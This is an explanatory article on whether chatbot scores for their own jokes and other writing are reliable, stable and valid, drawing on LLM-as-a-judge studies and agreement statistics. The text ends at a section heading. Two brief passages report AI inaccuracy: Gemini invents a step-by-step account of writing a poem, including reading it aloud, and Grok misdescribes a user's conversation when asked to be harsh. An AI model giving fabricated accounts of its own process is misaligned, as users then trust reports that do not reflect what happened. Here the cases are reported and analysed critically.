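# How reliable and stable are a chatbot's ratings of its own jokes and other creative work?

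## What happens when a chatbot is asked to score its own joke?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a vast body of text. People who ask a chatbot for a joke, poem or story often go on to ask how good it is, and the chatbot usually replies with a number out of ten. That number is a self-rating, a score that a model gives to something the same model wrote. Self-rating is a form of what researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", the practice of using a model, known as a model judge, to score writing. Researchers more often use model judges to score writing by other models or by people.

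Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke and gets the one about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. When the user asks how funny it is out of ten, the chatbot answers that it is a solid 7 and adds a sentence about the double meaning of "outstanding". A person who gave their own joke a 7 would usually have some opinion of it already, perhaps from the moment they thought of it, but the chatbot arrives at its 7 differently.

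### How the number arises

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on all the text available to it at that moment. This text, called the context, includes the user's request, the joke, the question about the joke and whatever part of the reply already exists. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The same process produces both the scarecrow joke and its score. Once the reply reaches "I'd give it a solid", a few digits have most of the probability, and the software draws one of them.

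Suppose that at this point the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3. (These figures are invented; a real model would leave a little probability on other tokens.) Over many askings, the average score would be 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1, although each individual score is a 6, 7 or 8. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far single results stray from their average, is 0.7. Two users who ask independently about the same joke get the same score if both draws give 6 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), both give 7 (0.25) or both give 8 (0.09), which adds up to 38% of the time. Their scores are one point apart 50% of the time, and in the remaining 12% one user gets a 6 and the other gets an 8. The model's probabilities are the same in both conversations, so any difference between the scores comes from the random draw.

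Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling so that they add up to 1. If the invented figures hold at temperature 1, then at 0.5 the probability of a 7 rises from 50% to 66%, and two requests give the same score half the time. At 2, the probability of a 7 falls to 42%, and two requests agree 35% of the time. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the scarecrow joke gets a 7 every time.

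Getting the same score every time at temperature 0 doesn't mean the model has a firm opinion. A second joke might have probabilities of 0.4 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.1 for an 8. Its average would be 6.7, clearly below the scarecrow joke's, yet both jokes would get a 7 every time at temperature 0. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) use the phrase "fixed randomness" for the broader problem. Researchers can fix the settings so that a model repeats its answer exactly, but the repeated answer is still a single sample from a distribution and may be misleading.

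The invented spread of 0.7 is close to what some real models show. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, read the digit probabilities directly from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, while it scored ordinary chatbot answers, not jokes, from 1 to 9. On one standard test set, the standard deviation averaged about 0.8 points when the model gave its score immediately and about 0.3 when it wrote a short explanation first. The smaller figure need not mean greater certainty, because Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the explanation itself. Once the model commits to one line of reasoning, the digit probabilities no longer reflect its initial doubt. They also had the model write its most likely explanation each time, so the 0.3 leaves out any variation that different explanations would have caused.

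In casual chat, a chatbot often gives the number first and the reasons after. Each token depends only on the text before it, so reasons that follow a 7 are written to justify a 7. If the chatbot had sampled a 6 instead, its next sentence would probably have explained why the joke fell short of a 7.

Scores also tend to cluster around a few values. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), who developed *G-EVAL*, an early method for scoring text with GPT models, noticed that one digit often dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that models mostly gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. A longer scale does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of answers using the score the model was most likely to give each answer. GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale, though ties fell from 35% to 24% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

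Scores for jokes cluster in the same way. *HumorRank* (2026), a project to rank models by how funny their output is, had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, score about 11 to 15 candidate jokes for each of 1,200 news headlines. The scale ran from 0 to 100 and had written bands such as "good" and "excellent". Most of the 17,317 scores fell in a narrow high range, and for one headline fifteen jokes received only six different scores: 87, 83, 82, 77, 74 and 62.

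A chatbot assigns a probability to every possible score, but the user sees only one number. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats the whole set of probabilities as the judge's assessment, whereas the usual procedure keeps only the most likely score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *JudgeMoE* that reducing the distribution to one number discards the judge's uncertainty. The user with the scarecrow joke would see the same 7 whether it had 95% of the probability or 40%.

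### Does the score report an earlier verdict?

A model can score its own joke without having formed a view of it during the writing, so a self-rating is in this respect more like a reader's review than an author's recollection. Only the joke's text and the network's computations over that text carry over to the score, and those computations would be much the same if the user had pasted in a scarecrow joke from somewhere else.

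Chatbots will produce recollections of their creative process on request. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan allow that a charitable reader could match some of the steps to something real. For instance, the choice of rhyming couplets did shape the later lines, because the early rhymes were in the context when the model generated the later ones. But they think the account is most likely a fabrication modelled on the many human descriptions of writing in the training data. A chatbot that rates its own joke "a solid 7" may likewise be imitating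 the many human ratings on the web.

Their second case had a different result. They told an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, that it had a temperature setting and asked whether the setting was high or low. At a low temperature, the model correctly estimated that it was low, citing the consistency of its recent responses. (At a high temperature, their printed example is garbled and doesn't give the right answer.) Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal form of introspection because the setting helped cause it: the temperature affects the text, the text goes into the context, and the estimate draws on the context. Features of a joke can likewise affect the score a model gives it, but any other reader of the joke has access to the same features.

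*Looking Inward* (2024) uses a stricter test: a model knows a fact by introspection only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, would not report it. By that standard, a model's rating of 7 for its own joke is not introspection if another model could have reached it by reading the joke. The experiments found some introspection in the leading models of the time, mostly on simple predictions of their own behaviour, but the models struggled when the behaviour was a long output such as a story. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that current models can in some circumstances answer accurately about their own internal states, but warned that they may also make such claims up. A self-rating might therefore draw on more than the joke's text, but neither paper is about joke ratings, and the claim that it does would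 need separate evidence.

An exception can occur with chatbots that write out their reasoning before they reply, as many newer ones do. That reasoning may include remarks on whether a pun works. The chatbot can use those remarks if they are still in the context when the user asks for a score, but it has only the joke to go on if the product has removed them.

### Reliability, stability and validity

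Three different things could be wrong with the scarecrow's 7, and they call for different checks.

Reliability is how closely scores agree when someone asks the same question again under the same conditions. A user could test it by pasting the same joke and question into ten new conversations and comparing the scores. Stability is how little scores change when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the question, the order of two jokes, or the user's mood. A chatbot at temperature 0 might answer "how funny is this?" with a 7 every time and "rate this joke" with an 8 every time, which would make it reliable but not stable. Validity is how well scores track the quality they are meant to measure. For a joke, that quality is how funny people find it, which can't be established by asking only the chatbot.

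A chatbot's score for its own joke can be consistent without measuring how funny the joke is. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, a chatbot might give an 8 to any joke with a pun in it and a 5 to everything else. Its scores would repeat perfectly and stay the same however the question was worded, but they would only measure whether a joke has a pun, so an audience sick of puns would find them useless or worse.

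*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared human and model ratings of Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny replies to a prompt. Overall funniness was most closely associated with empathy in the human ratings, but with novelty in GPT-4.1's. A model's ratings could therefore be perfectly consistent and still favor jokes that people don't find the funniest.

Poor reliability limits validity. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter says that a procedure which gives different results every time cannot be measuring anything. That is fair for pure noise, but most scores are only partly noisy, and averaging more of them reduces the random error. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, so the average of a thousand scores from the pun-loving chatbot would be a precise measure of a joke's puns rather than its quality.

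Researchers use these terms differently from paper to paper. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use "reliability" to mean a judge's consistency over repeated runs in which only the random draw differs. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use it to cover both "intrinsic consistency" and "human alignment". They test intrinsic consistency (stability, in the terms above) by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's instructions. Human alignment is close to validity. They compare a judge with people only after it has passed the consistency tests, because they reason that agreement with people is hard to interpret if the judge's own ratings vary too much.

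### How researchers measure agreement

Asking a chatbot to score a joke out of ten is pointwise judging, in which the model sees one text alone. In pairwise judging, the model sees two texts and chooses the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes drawbacks of both methods. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between texts and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices if the judge model changes. Pairwise judging requires many more judgments as the number of texts grows. Fifteen jokes need 15 scores but 105 comparisons, or 210 if the judge sees every pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues used both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

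Most comparisons of model and human scores use a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same items match. It runs from −1 (one order is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). If people rank four jokes A, B, C, D, funniest first, and a model ranks them A, C, B, D, then five of the six pairs of jokes are in the same order on both lists and one is reversed. Kendall's tau is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs, so (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho is calculated from the gaps between each joke's two ranks and is 0.8 for the same lists. The two figures are not interchangeable, and both ignore the level of the scores. A model that gives 7, 8 and 9 to jokes that people rate 2, 3 and 4 still gets a correlation of 1.

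The obvious way to compare repeated scores is to count how often they match, but this can overstate consistency because some matches happen by chance. Suppose a chatbot sorts 100 jokes into funny and not funny twice, calling 90 of them funny each time. If it had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, the two sortings would still have matched on about 82 jokes, so an actual match on 86 is only about four more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

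Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to scores on a scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores out of ten, disagreement is commonly measured as the square of the difference, so a 7 against an 8 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49. If a chatbot gave every joke a 7, its scores would match 100% of the time, but alpha would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. This seems appropriate, since the scores would not distinguish one joke from another.

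Whether the spread of 0.7 in the invented example matters depends on how far apart the jokes' average scores are. If the averages in a batch also have a standard deviation of 0.7, half of the variation in the scores comes from the draw, and alpha over repeated askings is about 0.5. If the averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, alpha rises to about 0.89. If it is only 0.3, as it might be when every joke gets about a 7, alpha falls to about 0.16, and a user who picks the top-scoring joke is mostly picking a lucky draw. Choi and colleagues treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value on a related coefficient. For alpha to reach 0.7 in this example, the averages would need a standard deviation of slightly more than one point.

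### How models became judges, and why jokes are a hard case

Using language models to judge chatbot responses became common in 2023, mainly because older tests no longer covered everything chatbots could do. A test with fixed answers can grade arithmetic, and older automatic measures could count how many words a summary shared with one written by a person, but neither is much use for grading responses to open requests, such as a travel blog post. Human raters could grade those, but they were slow and expensive.

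In March 2023, the Vicuna Team (2023) had GPT-4 grade their new chatbot and reported that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though they described the evaluation in a footnote as "fun and non-scientific". In May, *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had ChatGPT rate short stories. The researchers showed teachers its ratings and explanations for four of the stories, telling them that another teacher had written these, and the teachers found them reasonable. In June, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reported a much larger comparison. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of choices between chatbot answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

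That result did much to make model judges respectable, but it carries over less easily to jokes. The answers covered writing and role-play but also mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where some answers are plainly better than others. Agreement also fell from near 100% when one chatbot was far stronger than the other to about 70% when the two were close. A user who asks for ten jokes and wants the best one is comparing work by the same chatbot, so the differences in quality are probably small.

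Unlike a mark on a sum, a model's 7 for the scarecrow joke can also be checked only against other people's reactions, and people disagree about jokes. They disagree even about news summaries. Liu, Iter and colleagues cite a study in which people choosing between human and machine versions agreed barely more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. A pun that delights one listener often makes another groan, so an average score of 5 may not match anyone's opinion. A joke score is therefore valid only for a particular audience, and a user who types "how funny is this, out of ten?" has not specified one.

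## Does it give the same score when asked again?

A user who pastes the scarecrow joke into a new conversation and asks for a score again will usually get the same number or one close to it. But jokes from one chatbot often score within a point of each other, so a one-point shift can change which joke ranks first. Asking again in the same conversation would be a different test, because the first score would be in the context when the model generated the second.

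### How much scores move

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a test similar to a user asking for a score out of ten. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of answers to 29 requests from 1 to 10, fifty times per answer, at the default temperature of 1. The requests included writing and role-play as well as mathematics and coding, but the study was not about humour. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, close to the 0.7 in the invented scarecrow example. Yagubyan puts the 95% margin of error for a single score at 1.2 points either way. The difference between two scores carries the error of both, so its margin is about 1.7 points. If a chatbot gives one joke an 8 and another a 9, that is little evidence that the second is better.

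The margin could be even wider for jokes, because Yagubyan deliberately chose strong answers. Their scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room to rise.

Reliability is also harder to show when the answers being rated are similar, for the same reason that alpha falls when every joke gets about a 7. Yagubyan used the intraclass correlation, a measure much like alpha, and got 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

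The models also chose the better answer in each pair, again fifty times. On average, about 14% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. Each model was unanimous on roughly three in ten pairs, but on one reasoning question GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict accounted for only 44% of its runs. The least stable pairs were mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the changes may come from the order rather than the random draw.

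Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found lower reliability in some larger models. They tested three downloadable models as judges: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. Each model judged every item three times with the same prompt and settings, including a temperature of 0.6. One task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its news article. On this task, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen. Only Qwen came close to 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement.

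Another task used conversations from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The judge picked the better of two chatbots or declared a tie. Alpha was lower for every model, at 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

The models also scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek and Qwen had high alphas for coherence and factual consistency but very low ones for fluency, which covered grammar, word choice and sentence structure. The low alphas may mean that the scores changed between runs, or only that most of the summaries were about equally fluent.

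Changing the prompt did not help much. On the factual-consistency task, adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed alpha by less than 0.02 for every judge.

People might not be much more consistent, but Haldar and Hockenmaier couldn't check, because the datasets don't record anyone scoring the same item twice. They could only compare different people with one another. On MT-Bench, the alpha between human raters was 0.48, slightly below the alphas for DeepSeek and Qwen across their own repeated ratings. This comparison favors the models, because two people can disagree over taste, while a model has the same training each time it repeats a task.

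None of Haldar and Hockenmaier's tasks involved humour. A model that gives inconsistent answers about whether a summary matches its source seems unlikely to be more consistent about whether a pun is funny, but that is a guess based on a different kind of task.

### Picking the funniest joke twice

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on humour. It uses Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a prompt with the funniest card available. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) were given 4,947 rounds that people had played online. Each model played every round twice, each time picking the funniest of the same ten punchlines for the prompt.

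The models repeated their own choices between 49.5% (GPT-5.2) and 63.3% (Grok 4) of the time. Random picks would match 10% of the time, so the models clearly had preferences that persisted between runs. Correcting for this 10% chance rate, as Cohen's kappa does, gives about 0.44 for GPT-5.2 and 0.59 for Grok 4. A user who asks one of these models twice, in separate conversations, for the funniest of ten jokes could expect a different winner about a third to a half of the time.

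Fettach and colleagues shuffled the cards between the two runs, so this was not a strict repeat and the figures mix reliability with stability. A model that always picked the third card would match its earlier choice every time if the order stayed the same, but only 10% of the time after a shuffle. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the third position and Grok 4 the last, so keeping the cards in a fixed order might have given higher figures.

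Some of the consistency also had little to do with how well a punchline fitted its prompt. Fettach and colleagues built a simple statistical model that knew only each card's position and topic, such as sex or bodily functions, and never saw the prompt. It correctly predicted 36% of Grok 4's choices, though only 17% of GPT-5.2's. A model with a general liking for toilet humour will keep picking the same cards without weighing up the joke as a whole. (All five models also matched the human player's choice much less often than they matched their own.)

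Evidence from actual joke scores sounds more favourable. Tony Veale, who studies computational creativity at University College Dublin, had chatbots rate jokes from 0 to 100, sometimes with a justification and sometimes as a bare number. He writes in *The Parallax View* that both kinds of rating were "relatively stable when assessed at different times", although the bare numbers were consistently higher. The finding comes from his 2024 conference keynote, *You Talk Funny! Someday Me Talk Funny Too!*, which looked at whether models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could understand jokes and write their own. *The Parallax View* gives no figure for the stability, so it is hard to know how stable the ratings were.

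The two findings are compatible because even small changes in steady scores can change which joke is chosen. Suppose two jokes have average scores of 78 and 76 out of 100, and each score varies with a standard deviation of 3 when the chatbot is asked again. Most people would call those scores steady. Yet the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the joke with the lower average scores higher about 32% of the time. With ten jokes, there are more chances for one with a lower average to come first.

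When items are nearly tied, a model's scores can barely change between runs while their order changes a lot. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model twice estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. The typical estimate moved by less than 0.01, but the typical rank correlation between the two runs was only 0.40. In most of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was almost nothing to rank, and the closest two estimates typically differed by less than a billionth. Jokes are unlikely to be that evenly matched, but ten puns from the same chatbot may be close enough to cause a milder version of the problem.

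A repeated rating is therefore more trustworthy for telling whether the scarecrow joke is roughly a 7 or roughly a 3 than for picking the best of ten jokes. Picking the best depends on small gaps between scores, which noise obscures before it obscures large ones.

### The judge that nearly always gives a 7

A chatbot can also give steady scores without being able to tell jokes apart. Suppose it gives a 7 to 90% of jokes and an 8 to the rest, and picks the jokes that get an 8 at random each time. If a user has it score 100 jokes twice, about 81 will get a 7 both times (0.9 × 0.9) and about one will get an 8 both times (0.1 × 0.1). About 82% of the jokes therefore get the same score twice, even though the scores don't depend on the jokes at all.

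But chance alone would produce exactly 82% agreement with those proportions, so Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are both 0. Two scores differ by a point 18% of the time whether they are for the same joke or for different jokes, so knowing a joke's first score doesn't help predict its second.

A user who tests the chatbot on one joke would probably miss this. Over ten new conversations, the scarecrow joke would get an average of nine 7s and one 8, and there is a 35% chance that it would get only 7s. To see the problem, the user has to have the chatbot rate a batch of jokes twice and compare which ones get the high scores. Of the ten or so jokes that get an 8 in the first round, only about one gets an 8 in the second. A chatbot that gave 8s to the same ten jokes each time would produce the same mix of scores, but its kappa would be 1.

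Raw agreement can also mislead in real data. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that human judgments on MT-Bench agreed 82.7% of the time by a simple accuracy measure, almost the same as the figure for the imaginary chatbot, although the alpha was 0.48. The judgments did contain information about which answers were better, but much less than 82.7% suggests.

Veale's steady joke ratings could have a similar weakness. In *The Parallax View*, Veale also notes that chatbots tend to overrate jokes and give high scores even to non-jokes that look like jokes. One example is a riddle about what to call a person who speaks several languages, with the answer "a polyglot". If nearly everything gets a high score, the ratings will look stable even if the model can't tell a good joke from a dictionary definition. Calculating alpha over a varied batch of jokes would help show whether the ratings have this weakness.

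### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same score

In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) found that the same request often gets different scores even at temperature 0. In theory, the score should not change at that setting, because it removes the random draw. Lau took real questions and answers from a company's chatbot and had five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score each answer ten times. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and covered relevance, accuracy and completeness.

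Most of the models still gave varying scores at temperature 0. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were noticeably steadier than at temperature 1, but the two Claude models barely improved, and one of them varied more at 0 than at 1 when it scored completeness. Lau found that some replies broke the required format, which caused the software to misread or lose the score. This may account for part of the variation.

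Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, with variation that fell to zero on some measures, although Lau also concludes that no model was fully deterministic. This consistency is less impressive because, even at temperature 1, the model gave most answers full marks for accuracy in run after run. As with the near-constant judge, a model that gives almost everything the same score has little room to vary. Lau measured variation with standard deviations, which don't distinguish this kind of consistency from that of a model that reliably scores better answers higher than worse ones.

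The usual explanation for variation at temperature 0 is rounding error. Computers store most decimals with a tiny error, so changing the order of an addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A commercial service processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group can affect the order in which the chips add numbers inside the model, which shifts the token probabilities very slightly.

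Such a shift doesn't change the scarecrow joke's score if a 7 has a probability of 50% and an 8 has 30%. If the two are almost equal, though, it can change which token is most likely. The score is more likely to change when a chatbot writes an explanation first, because a near-tie can occur at any word. One changed word alters the context for the rest, and the new explanation may lead to a different number.

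Zhu and Zhang measured how often this kind of variation changes a model's answer. In a second experiment, they had a model rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem, then sent 100 of these requests again the next day, byte-for-byte identical. The full ranking was unchanged 78 times. Most of the changes were small. The top choice was the same 95 times, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. For models from four providers, the full ranking typically repeated between 74% and 88% of the time. A single joke score would probably repeat more often, because swapping any two of the ten solutions changes a full ranking.

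Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, using software that is meant to give the same result however busy the server is. The rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server had no other work, and 89.3% of the time when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy traffic can therefore cause about as much variation as they saw on commercial services, but they do not claim that it caused the variation there, because they could not inspect those services.

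Yagubyan's results at temperature 0 support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The average share of verdicts that went against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to technical causes like those above. Shuffling the order of the answers may also have contributed, if it continued in these runs. For one pair, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly, as they would if it always chose the answer that came first.

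A perfectly repeatable score is not necessarily a better one. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using their judges to check summaries: a single run at the normal temperature, a majority vote over three such runs, and a run with random sampling switched off. The figures below show balanced accuracy against human labels, where random guessing gets 50%.

| Judge | Single run (average) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
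|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes a judge less accurate. The evidence is thin, because accuracy fell by only 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points compared with a single sampled run, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. It is clearer that switching off sampling did not improve accuracy, while voting improved it for all three judges. Voting draws on more of the model's distribution than a run without sampling, which follows only one path through it.

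Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warn that results from "fixed randomness" can mislead. They had three models pick the best of five answers to reasoning questions 100 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. They then calculated how often the three models agreed in each repeat. Agreement was usually between about 0.40 and 0.47, but ranged from 0.17 to a perfect 1. A researcher who ran the test once with a fixed seed could have reported either extreme, and anyone using the same seed would have reproduced it exactly.

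### What a chat user cannot keep the same

Researchers generally reach a model through an API, an interface that lets programs send text to it directly. There they can often choose the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, though Zhu and Zhang came across one provider that accepted only a temperature of 0.6. Chat apps rarely offer this setting, so a user who retypes a question usually gets whatever amount of randomness the company has chosen.

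In a chat app, the context also includes more than the conversation on screen. The company typically adds hidden instructions about matters such as tone and safety, and it can change them at any time. Some apps also have a memory feature that adds notes from the user's earlier conversations, so even a new conversation is not an entirely fresh start. If those notes mention that the user loves puns, the scarecrow joke may get a higher score than it would in someone else's account. Many apps let users switch memory off, but the hidden instructions stay. Haldar and Hockenmaier, Yagubyan, and Zhu and Zhang all ran their models without a chat app, so their figures leave out both influences. It is not yet known how much either one changes a joke's score.

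The passage of time seems to matter less, at least over a few days. When Zhu and Zhang repeated their 100 ranking requests at intervals over two days, two runs on the same day typically gave identical rankings 80.5% of the time, compared with 80% for runs on different days. The variation was already present within a single afternoon, though they had first attributed it to an overnight change. A second round over five days gave almost the same result, although one day was somewhat less consistent than the others and nothing in the services' responses indicated this.

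A new version of the model is a bigger change. Yagubyan's two judges came from successive generations of OpenAI models, and their majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 requests. Each majority came from fifty runs, so most of that disagreement probably reflects differences between the models rather than chance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats four successive releases from the company MiniMax as four separate judges.

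Users may not know when such a change has happened. Zhu and Zhang point out that a provider can redirect a model name without a date to a newer version. A dated name is safer, but it fixes only the model, not the systems that run it, and changes to those systems can cause small differences in behaviour, according to Anthropic's documentation. A chat app may show only a product name. If the scarecrow joke got a 7 in the spring and gets an 8 in the autumn, the user can't tell from the two scores whether the model changed or the score varied by chance.

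## Does the score depend on how the question is worded?

A user can ask about the scarecrow joke in many ways, such as "how funny is this, out of five?", "grade this joke from A to E" or "be brutal, is this any good?" "Be brutal" asks for a harsher standard, so a lower score is reasonable. Asking for letters instead of numbers changes only the form of the answer. If A to E stands for 5 to 1, a joke that gets a 4 should also get a B, and if it gets a C, the score has changed for no good reason.

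Rewording the question tests whether a rating is stable only if it changes the form of the question and not the standard for judging the joke. For example, a comedy teacher who has already made up their mind about a joke would give it a lower mark if asked to judge it against professional stand-up, but not if asked to give a letter grade.

This section covers only first requests for a score. A user who disputes the score in a later message adds pressure, which is a separate problem.

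### Asking for a harsher judgment

In an online discussion of machine-written jokes, one user asked Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, to rate a rambling joke about a cat and a laser pointer. Claude gave it 6/10 but struggled to explain the humour. The user asked again, adding that many jokes would follow in separate conversations, some good and some bad, and that complete honesty was essential. This time Claude gave it 3/10 and accurately described how the joke wandered from one random idea to the next.

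This is a single observation, and probably not a self-rating, because the joke seems to have come from another model. The added sentence asked for honesty, but it also warned that some of the jokes would be bad, which is a reason to use the lower half of the scale. The model also gave the 6 before its explanation but the 3 after its criticism, so the criticism was already in the context when it generated the 3. One pair of scores can't show which of these differences mattered. Another user who tried something similar got a reply that called the joke disjointed and still gave it a 7.

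Corbinuw, a machinist who posted an amateur experiment on the forum LessWrong, describes a larger drop. Grok, the chatbot from xAI, gave the user's side of a long philosophical conversation 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it as a teacher would. It gave the same material a 4 when asked, in a separate session, to be as critical as possible.

This too is a single observation, and the two scores are not evidence of instability, because the requests set different standards. The written verdicts are more worrying, because a tougher standard doesn't justify misdescribing the text. The harsh verdict claimed that the user had no real interest in technical details, although the conversation included a technical exchange about cosmology.

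Corbinuw asked Grok, ChatGPT and Claude ten differently framed questions about each of two conversations, with each question in a new session. Framing accounted for 71% to 95% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 33% and 56% for two people who answered the same questions. These figures don't establish Corbinuw's conclusion that the models had no settled opinion to report, because a rater with a firm opinion who followed every instruction to be kind or harsh would also have a high percentage. The two people may have followed the instructions less closely, which could explain their lower percentages. With only ten questions per conversation, framing could also appear to explain a fair share of the variation by chance.

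A further test in the same post suggests that a missing opinion is not the whole explanation. Corbinuw had each model write down its conclusion about the user, then asked the ten questions again, showing the model only that summary. If a missing opinion were the whole explanation, the summary should have reduced the share of variation due to framing for all three models. That share fell for Claude, from 95% to 63%, and for Grok, from 92% to 80%, but rose for ChatGPT, from 71% to 85%.

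A researcher may reword the question deliberately to get a different score. Veale's joke generator asks a model to rate how offensive each joke is from 0 to 100, once from the viewpoint of the topic's keen supporters and once from that of its critics. It keeps the jokes with a large gap between the two ratings. One joke it kept, with a gap of 23 points, calls a trip to IKEA a great family activity "if you want to watch your parents get divorced". The ratings should differ because each request names a different audience. Veale has not yet checked whether the gaps match real audiences' reactions.

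Models can also adjust their scores too little when the prompt sets a new standard. A participant in the discussion about the cat joke tried many prompts on OpenAI's models and found none that reliably brought the scores for a set of weak jokes below 7 or 8. Even telling the models that non-sequiturs aren't funny made no difference. If a score stays at 7 even when the standard changes, its stability isn't a sign of reliability, because the model isn't answering the question.

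### A bare number or a number with reasons

Veale found that models consistently rated jokes higher when they gave only a score than when they also had to justify it, even though explaining a score shouldn't affect how funny the joke is. He calls the two kinds of rating "raw" and "cooked" and takes the gap as a sign that models overestimate jokes. But the gap alone doesn't show which rating is better, because a model that has to justify its score might list faults just to have something to write about. Only ratings from people could show which score is closer to an audience's view.

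*The Parallax View* doesn't test why the gap arises. One possible reason is that the model wrote its reasons before its score. A remark that the scarecrow pun is old would then have been part of the context, and may have made a 6 more likely than a 7. This explanation only works if the reasons came first, and Veale doesn't say whether they did.

Asking for a justification might also lower the score, even when the number comes first. Models learn from human writing, and people who explain their ratings, such as critics, may give lower marks than people who leave only a number of stars. The request could therefore make the reply resemble a critic's review. This explanation is a plausible guess.

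Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score probabilities were much less spread out after an explanation, though they didn't test this on jokes. A narrower spread alone wouldn't lower the average, so something else must push the scores down. Suppose an explanation changed the scarecrow joke's invented probabilities for a 6, 7 and 8 from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.05, 0.8 and 0.15. The scores would vary less but would still average 7.1.

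An experimenter could separate the first two explanations by asking for scores in three ways: a number alone, a number followed by reasons, and reasons followed by a number. If scores were lower only when the reasons came first, the written reasons would be responsible. If they were lower in both versions with reasons, then asking for reasons would be enough to lower them.

The contrast may also be weaker for chatbots that reason before they reply, because even when the user sees only a number, the chatbot may have first written several hidden paragraphs about the joke.

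### Reordering and relabelling the scale

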